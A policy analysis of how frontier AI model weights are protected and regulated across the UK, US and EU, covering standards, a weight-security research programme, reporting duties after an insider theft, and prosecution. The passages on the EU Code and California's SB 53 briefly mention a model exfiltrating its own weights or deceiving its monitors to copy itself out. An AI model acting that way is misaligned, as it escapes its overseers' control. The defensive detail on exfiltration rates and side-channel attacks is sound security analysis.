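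AISI learns little about the developer's security from either form of access. A model can do well on every test even if hundreds of employees can copy it. To find that out, AISI would have to inspect the company's systems, which it has no legal power to do.

| | Section 1513 | Executive Order 14409 | AISI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies with Defense Department AI contracts | Developers of closed models that agree to take part | Developers that agree to take part |
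| What the security terms cover | AI systems the department buys, including weights | Models shared with the government | Whatever AISI and the developer agree |
| What a company risks by refusing | Losing the contract | No penalty in the order, but possible pressure through other powers | No legal penalty |
| Position in December 2026 | Law in force; no contract clause apparent | Framework final but unpublished | Continues by agreement |

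### Does the American scheme keep models from AISI?

The order does not mention AISI or forbid companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It gives the US government access before "other trusted partners". Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether those partners could include foreign governments.

The White House went further in September, when its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first, and that it was policy "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and said it was working with the US government to widen access. Mythos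 5.1 was the second Anthropic model in a month that AISI did not receive, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had since reversed its position, and that American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House. The Straits Times relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The claim rests on one newspaper's reporting, and neither the companies nor the administration had commented. Two days later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the framework prevents sharing with foreign governments, because the framework is secret.

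The September request worked without a legal ban. Anthropic withheld a model from AISI, and the UK had no power to demand it. The EU has more formal power because its AI Office can require access to a model on the European market. A developer that refused at the US government's request would be breaking European law.

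## Voluntary guidance, standards and the UK research programme

The UK relies mainly on advice to protect model weights. The government published three sets of voluntary guidance on AI security between 2023 and 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, turned the last of them into a standard in December 2025. None of these documents sets a minimum level of protection for a frontier model's weights. In January 2026 the government asked for views on a research programme that deals with weights directly, but no results appear to be public yet.

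### From a few companies to everyone

The first document, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, appeared on 27 October 2023, a few days before the UK hosted an international AI safety summit. The government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and six companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) did so, according to its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. *Emerging processes* gave readers a list of practices to compare those policies with. It was voluntary and meant only for frontier developers, as a "potential menu for a very small number of AI organisations".

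One of its nine chapters covers security, "including securing model weights". Only one of that chapter's eight practices mentions weights. It advises developers to understand the assets in their AI systems, including training data and weights, and "take appropriate action to protect them". The others are more general and include checking suppliers, planning for incidents, screening staff according to their role, and making the board responsible for security.

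Unlike the UK's later guidance, the 2023 document also matched security measures to a model's level of risk. It suggested that developers decide in advance which protections each level requires, and prepare to pause if those protections were not ready. They would assess the risks before training, because a dangerous model can do harm if someone steals it, even if the developer never releases it. The document also suggested that developers tell security agencies about the cybersecurity measures they use during development. Three days after its publication, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set out to make similar reports compulsory in the United States.

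The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, CISA, led the second document, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, in November 2023. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 21 other agencies and ministries helped to write it and that 18 countries, including the whole G7, endorsed it. The NCSC wrote the guidelines mainly for providers of AI systems, whether they host a model themselves or use someone else's over the internet, as a small company might when it adds a chatbot to its booking website.

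The guidelines explain that an attacker can copy a model directly, by getting the weights, or indirectly, by sending it many queries. They recommend "standard cybersecurity best practices" against direct copying and controls on the query interface against indirect copying. They also advise developers to compute a cryptographic hash of the weights as soon as training ends. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one weight changes the hash, so anyone with the original hash can detect tampering. This advice is sensible for the booking website. For a frontier developer, however, standard best practice means roughly RAND's SL1 or SL2, which should stop amateurs and opportunists but not organised criminals or states.

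The third document, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), is broader still, covering any business or individual that creates, adapts or deploys AI, except academics whose systems will never go into use. Its one provision on weights is that developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" if the weights or training data might be confidential. The Code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

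The confidentiality condition sensibly exempts developers who publish their weights. But the Code does not define "proportionate", and the same requirement applies to a frontier developer and to a shop that has fine-tuned a small model. Some other provisions would also make theft harder. Developers must keep an inventory of their assets, develop in separate environments with restricted access, and protect their interfaces, for example by limiting how fast outsiders can query a model. The Code recommends, but does not require, using independent security testers.

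### Why the Code stayed general and voluntary

The UK government received 123 responses to a draft of the Code. Its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) records that 80% of those who answered the relevant question supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard. 45% thought the draft gave enough detail to improve security, and 32% thought it did not. The government commissioned an implementation guide from the technology company Kainos, but declined to add more detailed provisions to the Code because it "did not want to make it prescriptive".

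A few respondents wanted the requirements to be compulsory, some of them immediately. The government replied that its own approach had support. But in the foreword, Peter Kyle, then Science Secretary, repeated Labour's promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI developers.

The government therefore seems to have planned a voluntary code for the whole economy and a law for frontier developers. Only the code exists, so the main current British guidance on securing frontier weights is one sentence written for every kind of AI business.

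### The European standard

The government sent the Code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, to turn into a global standard. It preferred ETSI to other standards bodies because industry has a key role there, the standards are free to read and the process is usually fast. ETSI issued a first version in April 2025 as a technical specification and adopted a revised version as a full European Standard on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

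ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats the Code's sentence on weights word for word, so it is no more specific. It also has the same wide audience and the same exemption for academic research. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the trade association techUK, traces the standard to both the NCSC guidelines and the Code. The UK thus got its text adopted across Europe within a year, which is quick for a standard.

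The standard makes the Code easier to use in contracts. ETSI has a companion document on how to assess whether an AI system conforms, so a bank could require a supplier to meet the standard and ask for proof. For model weights, though, an assessor would have to decide what protection is proportionate without any figures for staff access or outgoing data, or a named attacker to defend against. The standard also does not appear to be one of the harmonised standards that would let a developer presume compliance with Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

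### The secure AI infrastructure programme

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI and the NCSC jointly run the research programme, which addresses the security of the most valuable models. The UK government asked for views on it on 29 January 2026, saying it wanted "cutting-edge methods to protect model weights" and hoped to make the UK a trusted place to develop frontier AI. Companies and researchers had a month to send up to five unclassified pages. Officials asked what each technology would cost, how soon it would be ready, whether existing data centres could add it, and who would buy it.

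The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation that promotes hardware-based protection, recommends this technology in its published response but acknowledges its limits (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2026). The response covers five of the government's eight research areas and leaves out separation between networks, the monitoring of chip interconnects, and the collection of security data across whole systems.

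#### Separation between networks

A cross-domain solution is a controlled gateway between two networks with different levels of trust. Defence and intelligence agencies use them to move documents in and out of secret systems. Some include a data diode, a link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data physically cannot flow back. Others take each message apart, check that it contains only what it should, and build a fresh copy for the other side.

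An AI developer could keep the weights on the inner network and let only questions in and answers out. An intruder who took over the inner machines would have to get the weights out through a gateway that passes only short pieces of text.

If 10,000 people each receive answers at 50 tokens a second, with about four bytes per token, the gateway carries 2 megabytes a second, which is less than many home broadband connections can handle. At that rate, a thief could still copy out a 1,400-gigabyte model in about eight days. The gateway therefore has to check the content as well as limit the speed. A thief would then have to disguise the weights as believable prose, which would take far longer.

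These gateways are well established in government but largely unproven in AI. They have also tended to be expensive, specialised products, and the programme's use of the word "commodity" suggests that the government wants cheaper versions. Researchers may be the most affected, because they copy partly trained models, inspect their inner workings and change the code many times a day. A gateway that suits a finished chatbot would make much of that work very slow.

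#### Proving what a machine is running

Attestation is used mainly to detect tampering. When a server starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it and stores the hashes in a security chip. The chip signs a report of these hashes, and another machine compares them with an approved list. If somebody has altered the firmware, the hashes won't match, and the operator can keep the server away from the weights. The programme aims for this evidence to cover everything from the hardware to the weights and the components of AI agents.

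Secure start-up is already common on individual servers. Extending it to a whole cluster is harder, because every software update changes the list of approved hashes, and a mistake in that list could stop thousands of healthy machines. Suppliers also use different formats for their reports. The Confidential Computing Consortium recommends research on a common format for AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia hardware.

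Attestation can only show that a machine matches the approved version. If an attacker poisoned the training data before anyone approved the model, the poisoned weights would still pass. The programme also plans to look at formal methods, which prove mathematically that code meets its specification. They can remove whole classes of error, but they take so much skilled work that engineers usually reserve them for small, critical pieces of software.

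#### Copy protection for weights

The government calls its third area digital rights management, the term for the technology that stops people copying films and e-books. The method the Consortium proposes builds on attestation:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys.
2. A server that needs to run the model sends an attestation report.
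3. The developer's key service compares the report with its list of approved hardware and software.
4. If they match, the service releases the key into a sealed part of the server, which decrypts the weights there. Otherwise the server gets no key.

Anyone who stole the disks or copied the file from storage would get only encrypted data. A cloud company could host the model without being able to read it.

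Copy protection for films has a poor record, partly because viewers can always record the screen. Weights are easier to protect in one respect, since customers need only the model's answers, not the file. But locking up the weights does not prevent distillation, which is training another model on those answers and is the equivalent of recording the screen.

The parts are already commercially available, so the technology is fairly mature for a finished model that rarely changes. It is less practical in research, where each change to the code would need a new approval. The model also can't start if the key service fails. An insider who can edit the list of approved software could add a program that copies the weights out, so changes to the list need approval from at least two people.

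#### Confidential computing that others can verify

Copy protection works only if the sealed part of the server is secure. The Consortium describes a "trust gap" between the owner of a model and the company that hosts it. Ordinary cloud security keeps outsiders out but often lets the host's own administrators read the weights, so customers have to rely on contracts and certificates. Confidential computing is meant to give customers evidence that the weights are protected, so that they don't have to trust the host.

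Confidential computing is already on sale for processors and some AI chips, and it can slow a large model by as little as a few per cent. It is weaker against determined attackers. The programme specifically calls for better protection against side channels, which are clues such as timing, power use or patterns of memory access that reveal what a sealed system is doing. In October 2025, academics in the United States published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from supposedly sealed Intel and AMD systems. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory.

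The attack needed physical access to the machine, so a developer that relies on confidential computing still has to consider who can enter the server room. A technician in a rented data centre may be a bigger threat than the cloud company's management. The Consortium adds that the connections to AI chips may not be fully protected and that secrets can leak through logs and debugging tools.

#### Monitoring the traffic between chips

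Because a frontier model's weights are spread over many chips, a thief inside the cluster may first have to gather the pieces. The chips exchange data over high-speed networks called interconnects. Large clusters commonly use links of 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second. A single such link could deliver a 1,400-gigabyte model to one machine in 28 seconds.

Traffic between machines on a data centre's interconnect doesn't pass through the firewalls at the edge of the data centre. Security software on the servers may miss it too, because the interconnect lets one machine read another's memory without involving the main processor. The programme is looking for ways to detect an intruder who moves from machine to machine or pulls data across the interconnect.

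Speed is the main difficulty. A thousand chips with 400-gigabit links can exchange 400 terabits a second, far too much to copy and inspect. A monitoring system would have to count or sample the traffic and look for unusual patterns. That might work well during a long training run, when the same exchanges repeat for weeks, but less well on a research cluster, where traffic changes daily. This is probably the least developed of the five areas. Monitoring also can't stop a theft unless it triggers a response within seconds, and an automatic response to a false alarm could halt a training run that costs millions of dollars.

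#### The remaining three areas

**Advanced cryptography** includes computing on encrypted data, which would protect the weights even if the chip's security were broken, but it is still too slow for large models. The Consortium prefers to focus on encryption that future quantum computers can't break, since an attacker could store encrypted traffic today and read it years later. That risk matters more for users' medical or financial records than for weights, which lose much of their value once better models appear.

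**Observability** means collecting enough data from the whole system to notice a break-in and reconstruct what happened. For example, the data could expose an engineer who copies weights at an odd hour. Collecting more data partly conflicts with the Consortium's warning about logs, because every extra record can also leak secrets.

**Defences against adversarial machine learning** deal with attackers who learn about a model from its answers. The Consortium accepts that developers cannot fully prevent this extraction and suggests monitoring queries and limiting their rate. Both measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts.

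### Results so far

The government said the responses would help it refine its priorities and plan near-term pilots in a controlled environment, and that it might publish a summary. It had not added one to the programme's web page by May 2026 and does not appear to have published one since. It also does not appear to have published a budget, a list of funded projects or any pilot results.

Responsibility for the programme may also have shifted. By October 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, worked across the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. By then, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had taken on cybersecurity. It is unclear which department now leads the work on weights.

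The pilots that ministers announced that month aimed to secure government systems rather than AI models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that two projects using frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in those systems.

In the same announcement, the government promised details "in the coming months" of support for AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they have developed and tested their systems. Some of the programme's technology could help, since attestation can show which weights a machine is running. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported Narayan's suggestion that Britain could draw on its history of chip design to build this field.

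The AI Security Institute (AISI) is also starting to write guidance for frontier developers again. In September 2026 the Prime Minister committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely. On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out a plan to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards. AISI stressed that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The 2025 Code took the same route from guidance to standard, but this plan is for the companies whose weights are most valuable to thieves.

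### American guidance from NIST and CAISI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, has written more about weights than the UK has in its Code. In July 2024 it published a generative AI supplement to its advice on secure software development. The supplement lists protecting weights from unauthorised access and alteration as its own task and recommends, for example, storing weights separately from training data.

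A NIST draft on the misuse of powerful models, revised in January 2025, went further. It advised developers to consider who might want to steal a planned model and whether their defences could stop them. If the model would be safe only as long as its weights stayed secret, the developer should delay developing it until security was good enough. This resembles the UK's 2023 suggestion that developers prepare to pause. NIST does not appear to have finalised the draft.

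NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies too, but the US government has well-used ways of making it binding. Federal agencies must follow NIST's main catalogue of security controls, and in August 2025 NIST proposed versions of the catalogue adapted to AI, including one for AI developers. The Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors, CMMC, also relies on NIST requirements. If NIST wrote a good control for protecting model weights, officials could require it in contracts without a new law. The UK can do something similar through government purchasing, but it has not yet tied the AI Code to a scheme as large as CMMC.

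NIST's AI centre, CAISI, mostly tests models. In January 2026, the same month as the British call, it asked industry how to secure AI agents, a request that was more about attackers hijacking agents than stealing their weights. AISI now lists a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" among its partners, apparently CAISI under a new name. Neither NIST nor CAISI seems to have published a research agenda on weights as specific as the UK's eight areas, although American defence and intelligence agencies may be funding similar work in secret.

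### Four international commitments

Governments have also asked companies to make public commitments on security. The wording on model weights has changed across four sets of these commitments since 2023.

| Commitment | Who made it | What it promises on weights |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven American companies, later joined by others | To invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights" |
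| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Issued by the G7 governments for any organisation developing advanced AI | Robust physical, cyber and insider controls, which "may include securing model weights" |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the UAE | The White House promise, plus a published safety framework covering security for unreleased weights |
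| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | No specific promise on weights reported |

The White House text was the most concrete about daily practice. Companies agreed to limit access to employees whose jobs required it, set up a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those on the market in mid-2023, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues.

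The G7 code covers more organisations but is looser, because securing weights is only one measure that its controls "may include", though elsewhere it calls for a secure environment with limited access.

The Seoul commitments, which the UK and South Korea announced together, repeated the White House phrase. Each company also promised to publish a framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep below those limits, including by securing model weights. Outsiders could then at least check whether a company had published a framework and how the framework covered theft.

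The Paris Call seems to be a step back on this subject. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. An alert could help other companies after a theft, but it would not make the first theft harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

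Some of the earlier promises now appear in law. Recital 115 of the EU's AI Act lists weights, algorithms, servers and data sets in almost the same words as the G7 code. California's SB 53 uses the White House's phrase "unreleased model weights". The White House text also says weights should be released "only when intended", which supports the broader reading of California's duty, in which it covers any weights a company has not published.

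### Guidance that companies can ignore

Critics of the UK's approach can point out that a company could ignore all of this guidance without penalty, and perhaps without anyone noticing. The Code has no list of signatories and does not require companies to report on how they follow it. The NCSC describes itself in *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* as "not a policy department or a regulator". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI depends on developers' goodwill even to test their models.

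Defenders of voluntary guidance usually argue that rules have to wait for research. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system, so companies could not have obeyed a law requiring one. A premature rule might also lock companies into a technology that later fails, as could have happened if a law had required confidential computing before the attacks of 2025.

This defence is convincing for training at SL5, because no developer can buy a proven gateway that lets hundreds of researchers work on a frontier model without slowing them down, or a reliable monitor for a 400-terabit interconnect. The defence is weaker for sites that only run finished models, since RAND now thinks developers can build those to SL5 with proven technology if users accept the restrictions.

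The argument for waiting for more research is very weak for SL3. Limiting the number of people who can copy the weights, requiring two people to approve sensitive code and hiring outsiders to test the defences are management decisions that need no new science. The EU has already put many such measures into its Code of Practice for developers. The UK could require SL3 protection against criminal groups and insiders now, and leave SL4 and SL5 until its pilots have produced results.

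Making the existing British Code compulsory would achieve much less. A developer would have a legal duty to provide "proportionate" protection and could argue that whatever it already did was proportionate. A useful rule would have to specify the kind of attacker that developers must protect against, as the third draft of the EU's Code did.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests an order that takes both sides into account. It names three building blocks for regulating frontier models, starting with standard-setting. The others are reporting to regulators, so that they can see what companies are doing, and some means of making companies comply. On weights, the UK has worked only on standards, and mostly with one for ordinary businesses. It could require reporting before the research is finished, and the reports would show officials which of the eight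 areas companies most need help with.

Research may also depend on regulation to create demand for its results. The government asked respondents who was likely to buy better security, which suggests it was unsure there would be enough customers. The Consortium answered that regulation increasingly drives adoption, and gave the EU's AI Act and data protection law as examples. Britain has had this problem before with CHERI, a chip design from the University of Cambridge and the American institute SRI that blocks many common attacks on computer memory. Work on it began in 2010, and Arm shipped prototype boards in 2022 with support from a government programme, but most computers still don't use it. If the new programme produces a good gateway for AI clusters, developers will have to pay for it and accept slower research, and British law currently gives them no reason to do so.

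## What the law requires after a theft

A developer whose model weights are stolen may have to tell the authorities, and the thief has probably committed a crime. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must report a theft of weights within five days. California, New York and Illinois require a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, and the UK has no rule that clearly applies to the developer. Prosecutors in each place have laws they could use against the thief, but what they would have to prove differs considerably from place to place.

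### A theft on a Sunday night

Suppose a large developer has offices in London and California and sells access to a closed-weight frontier model in Europe and the United States. It has signed the EU's Code and keeps a copy of the weights in a rented cage in a data centre near London. At 11 p.m. on Sunday 13 December 2026, an employee with a valid login copies all 1,400 gigabytes of the weights to a server abroad. The security team finds out at 9 a.m. on Monday. Customers have noticed nothing, and nobody has been harmed.

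Most of the deadlines run from the moment the company becomes aware of the incident, so its lawyers should record that time. New York's rule will be stricter, because its deadline can start to run once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't gain time by prolonging its investigation.

### By Tuesday morning

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, sets the shortest deadline. It doesn't list AI developers, but it covers cloud providers, including some that sell software over the internet. A developer that sells access to a model may well count as one. The directive also covers cloud providers from outside the EU that offer services there, and they must appoint a representative in a member state.

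If NIS2 applies, the developer must report any "significant" incident to the national authority. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. Under a 2024 regulation for cloud and data centre companies, an incident is significant if it could lead to the theft of the company's trade secrets, or to a direct loss of more than €500,000 (or 5% of turnover, if lower). The theft of frontier weights should meet the trade secret test even if the service never went down.

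The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has similar deadlines but is not yet law. A government factsheet, *Incident reporting*, describes a "light-touch" notification to the regulator within 24 hours, with a copy to the NCSC, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The bill would also cover significant incidents that affect the security of systems without immediately disrupting a service, according to Business Quarter.

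Even so, the data centre's operator would probably not have to report this theft, because the employee used the developer's own login, servers and network line, and the operator's systems worked as they should. This is likely even though the bill defines a data centre incident broadly, including one that "could have had" a significant impact. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists a Lords amendment proposed by Baroness Neville-Jones that would delete those words. Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with cyber security and resilience bill* notes that operators would also have to alert customers whom a significant incident may affect. That would help a developer if one of the operator's technicians had opened the cage, but here the developer already knows about the theft.

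The developer itself would have to report the theft only if British law treated it as a cloud provider or another regulated service. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that the government had broadened the data that providers must consider when deciding whether an incident is reportable. The broader test is more likely to cover weights, which are the developer's own data rather than a customer's.

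Whatever the law requires, the company has good reason to call the NCSC and the police on Monday, because they may be able to trace the stolen copy. Under the White House task force's October instruction on security incidents, it would also be expected to tell the US government.

### By Thursday morning

The UK's current rules, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, require cloud providers to tell the Information Commissioner within 72 hours about an incident that has a substantial impact on their service. Copying model weights without disrupting the service has no such impact. The regulations don't cover data centre operators, so in December 2026 neither company in this example would have to report the theft under them.

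British data protection law also has a 72-hour deadline, which could matter more. If the employee took customers' conversations along with the weights, the developer would have to report the loss of the conversations to the Information Commissioner unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The weights might also count as personal data if someone could extract personal details from them, as researchers have done with some models.

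### By Saturday: the EU's AI Office

Under the Code of Practice, as reproduced by Zacherl, the developer must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach. This requirement covers the theft of model weights, although the Code refers to breaches that the "involvement" of a model led to, which suggests a model that attacks something rather than one that is stolen. The Code explicitly includes the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which its glossary defines as access to or transfer of the weights by the model itself "and/or an unauthorised actor".

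The employee's valid login would give him only a weak argument that he was authorised, because he had permission to work with the weights but not to send them abroad. The Code's definition of insider threats also includes people who infiltrate a company for industrial espionage.

The initial report must cover:

- when the incident started and ended
- the resulting harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events
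- which model was involved, and how
- what the company has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. An incident can count as resolved while the thief still has the file, because under the glossary's definition the company has to assess and reduce the remaining risk but repair the harm only "if possible".

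The Code exempts models weaker than the best open-weight model from its security commitment, but not from its reporting commitment. A signatory might therefore still have to report the theft of an old model that the Code no longer required it to protect.

A developer that hasn't signed the Code has more room to argue that it need not report a theft. Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to report "serious incidents", which the Act defines in terms of harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of weights isn't on that list. The AI Office could argue that the theft of a file worth hundreds of millions of euros is serious harm to property, and the company could answer that it still has its own copy.

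### By 29 December: California

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer does not have to report a theft that causes neither.

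None of the law's other definitions covers theft alone. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires the model itself to do something such as carry out a cyberattack or help make a weapon, on a scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Another, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The company might therefore have to report a model that tricked its monitors to copy itself out, but it doesn't have to report an employee who takes the same file.

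SB 53 also requires developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For stolen weights, this duty applies only after the theft has hurt somebody, because until then the theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident.

The law's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" more broadly, to include damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, because they must work on the risk of such incidents, but it doesn't require the company to report anything.

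### From January: New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Assembly's version of the RAISE amendment, has the same death-or-injury test as California's law, as does SB 315. Both give developers only 72 hours to report. New York developers report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois developers report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

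Suppose that in February 2027 someone uses the stolen copy to plan an attack that injures a passer-by. Because the theft has resulted in bodily injury, it becomes reportable in California, and arguably in the other two states, even though the copying happened before their laws took effect. But the developer has no record of what people ask a stolen copy, so it would probably learn of the link from the police, if at all.

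New York originally planned a much wider duty. The earlier wording listed the theft of model weights, their accidental release and unauthorised access to them as safety incidents, according to the National Law Review. An event counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The theft near London would very likely have met that test. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records.

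### Reports and fines compared

| Rule | Must the developer report this theft? | To whom and by when | Maximum fine for not reporting | Maximum fine for poor security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, if it signed the Code; arguable if not | AI Office; 5 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
| EU NIS2 | Yes, if it counts as a cloud provider | National authority; 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | At least 2% or €10 million for "essential" companies; 1.4% or €7 million for "important" ones | The same |
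| California SB 53 | Only after death or injury | Office of Emergency Services; 15 days | $1 million per violation | None directly; $1 million for breaking its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Only after death or injury | Department of Financial Services; 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | None directly; the same amounts for breaking its own framework |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Only after death or injury | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | None directly; the same amounts for breaking its own framework (from 2028) |
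| UK regulations of 2018 | No | Information Commissioner; 72 hours | £17 million | £17 million, for regulated services only |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | Only if it counts as a regulated service | Regulator and NCSC; 24 and 72 hours | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | The same, for regulated services only |

Under NIS2, member states set their own maximum fines, but each maximum must be at least the higher of the two amounts listed. The British maximum comes from Shelby (2026), an Oxford computer scientist's analysis of the UK bill. In the three American states, every frontier developer must report, but only large ones face these fines.

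The AI Act's maximum fine for a developer with worldwide turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. A $1 million fine in California is about 0.01% of that turnover, so the company would probably worry more about the publicity.

A theft doesn't prove that security was inadequate, since good defences can fail. This developer would still have difficulty defending its security to the AI Office, because the Code requires signatories to plan for insiders and suggests limits on how much data can leave, and one person sent out the entire file over an ordinary connection. The Code's glossary describes the outside attackers that signatories must plan for as about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That is close to RAND's SL3 and gives the Code a firmer minimum than its main text suggests. The glossary doesn't specify equivalent resources for insiders, so the AI Office would have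 to judge what the developer should have been able to stop.

In California, a company could be fined for poor security only if it had broken a specific promise in its published framework. It could also be fined for making a materially misleading statement after the theft about how it follows that framework.

### Does an injury test make sense for theft?

An injury test keeps trivial events out of the reporting system. A frontier developer may see many unauthorised attempts to access its weights each year, most of them harmless, and a small state office can't examine them all. Each report is also another description of the company's weaknesses that someone could steal.

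These reasons justify excluding failed attempts and minor slips, but not the loss of a complete frontier model, which should be very rare. The harm from such a theft comes later, and a report is most useful before then. Officials could warn other developers that may employ the same recruit or use the same faulty software, and hospitals and power companies could prepare for attacks by someone with a capable model and no safeguards. New York's original test would have covered the theft of a whole model without covering every suspicious login.

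The UK has the opposite problem. The test in its bill is broad, but it may not apply to the company that was robbed. The AI clause the government tabled in October could eventually lead to a reporting duty for developers. The lack of such a duty is one of the gaps the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified.

### What prosecutors must prove

| Offence | Main things to prove | Longest sentence |
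|---|---|---|
| US economic espionage | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years |
| US theft of trade secrets | The defendant took a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that this would injure the owner | 10 years |
| UK National Security Act 2023, section 2 | The defendant obtained, copied or disclosed a trade secret without authority, knew or should have known this, and had a link to a foreign power | 14 years |
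| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 1 | The defendant knowingly gained unauthorised access to a program or data | 2 years |
| German Trade Secrets Act, section 23 | The defendant unlawfully took a trade secret to compete, for gain, to benefit someone else or to harm the owner | 3 years, or 5 in serious cases |

Published weights are not a secret, so none of the trade secret offences protects an open-weight model.

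### The United States and the Ding case

The two American offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Both require that the information be valuable because it is secret, and that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Poor security can therefore give a thief a defence, as well as making the theft easier.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google in California, is the best-known person to face these charges over AI. According to prosecutors, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. He copied text into the Notes app on his company laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. In about a year, he took more than 1,000 files on Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During that time, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founded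 another.

Google uncovered the scheme in December 2023, and the FBI arrested him the following March. His lawyers argued at trial that documents open to thousands of Google employees could not be trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

Economic espionage is usually the harder charge to prove, because prosecutors have to link the theft to a foreign state, not just a foreign company. In Ding's case they had unusually clear evidence of his purpose from his application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he wrote of helping China to match international standards in computing infrastructure.

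Ding took know-how about computing systems, and the charges did not concern model weights. The same offences should cover weights, because they are secret, valuable and usually well guarded. They are less certain to cover the employee near London, because the act applies to conduct abroad only if the offender is an American citizen or permanent resident, or if a step that furthered the crime took place in the United States. To meet the second condition, prosecutors would look for something like a login to a server in California.

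### The United Kingdom

British prosecutors would not have this difficulty, because the copying took place in England. Section 2 of the National Security Act also requires less of the victim than American law does. It covers a trade secret if the owner could reasonably be expected to protect it, whether or not the owner did, so the developer's poor controls would not defeat the case.

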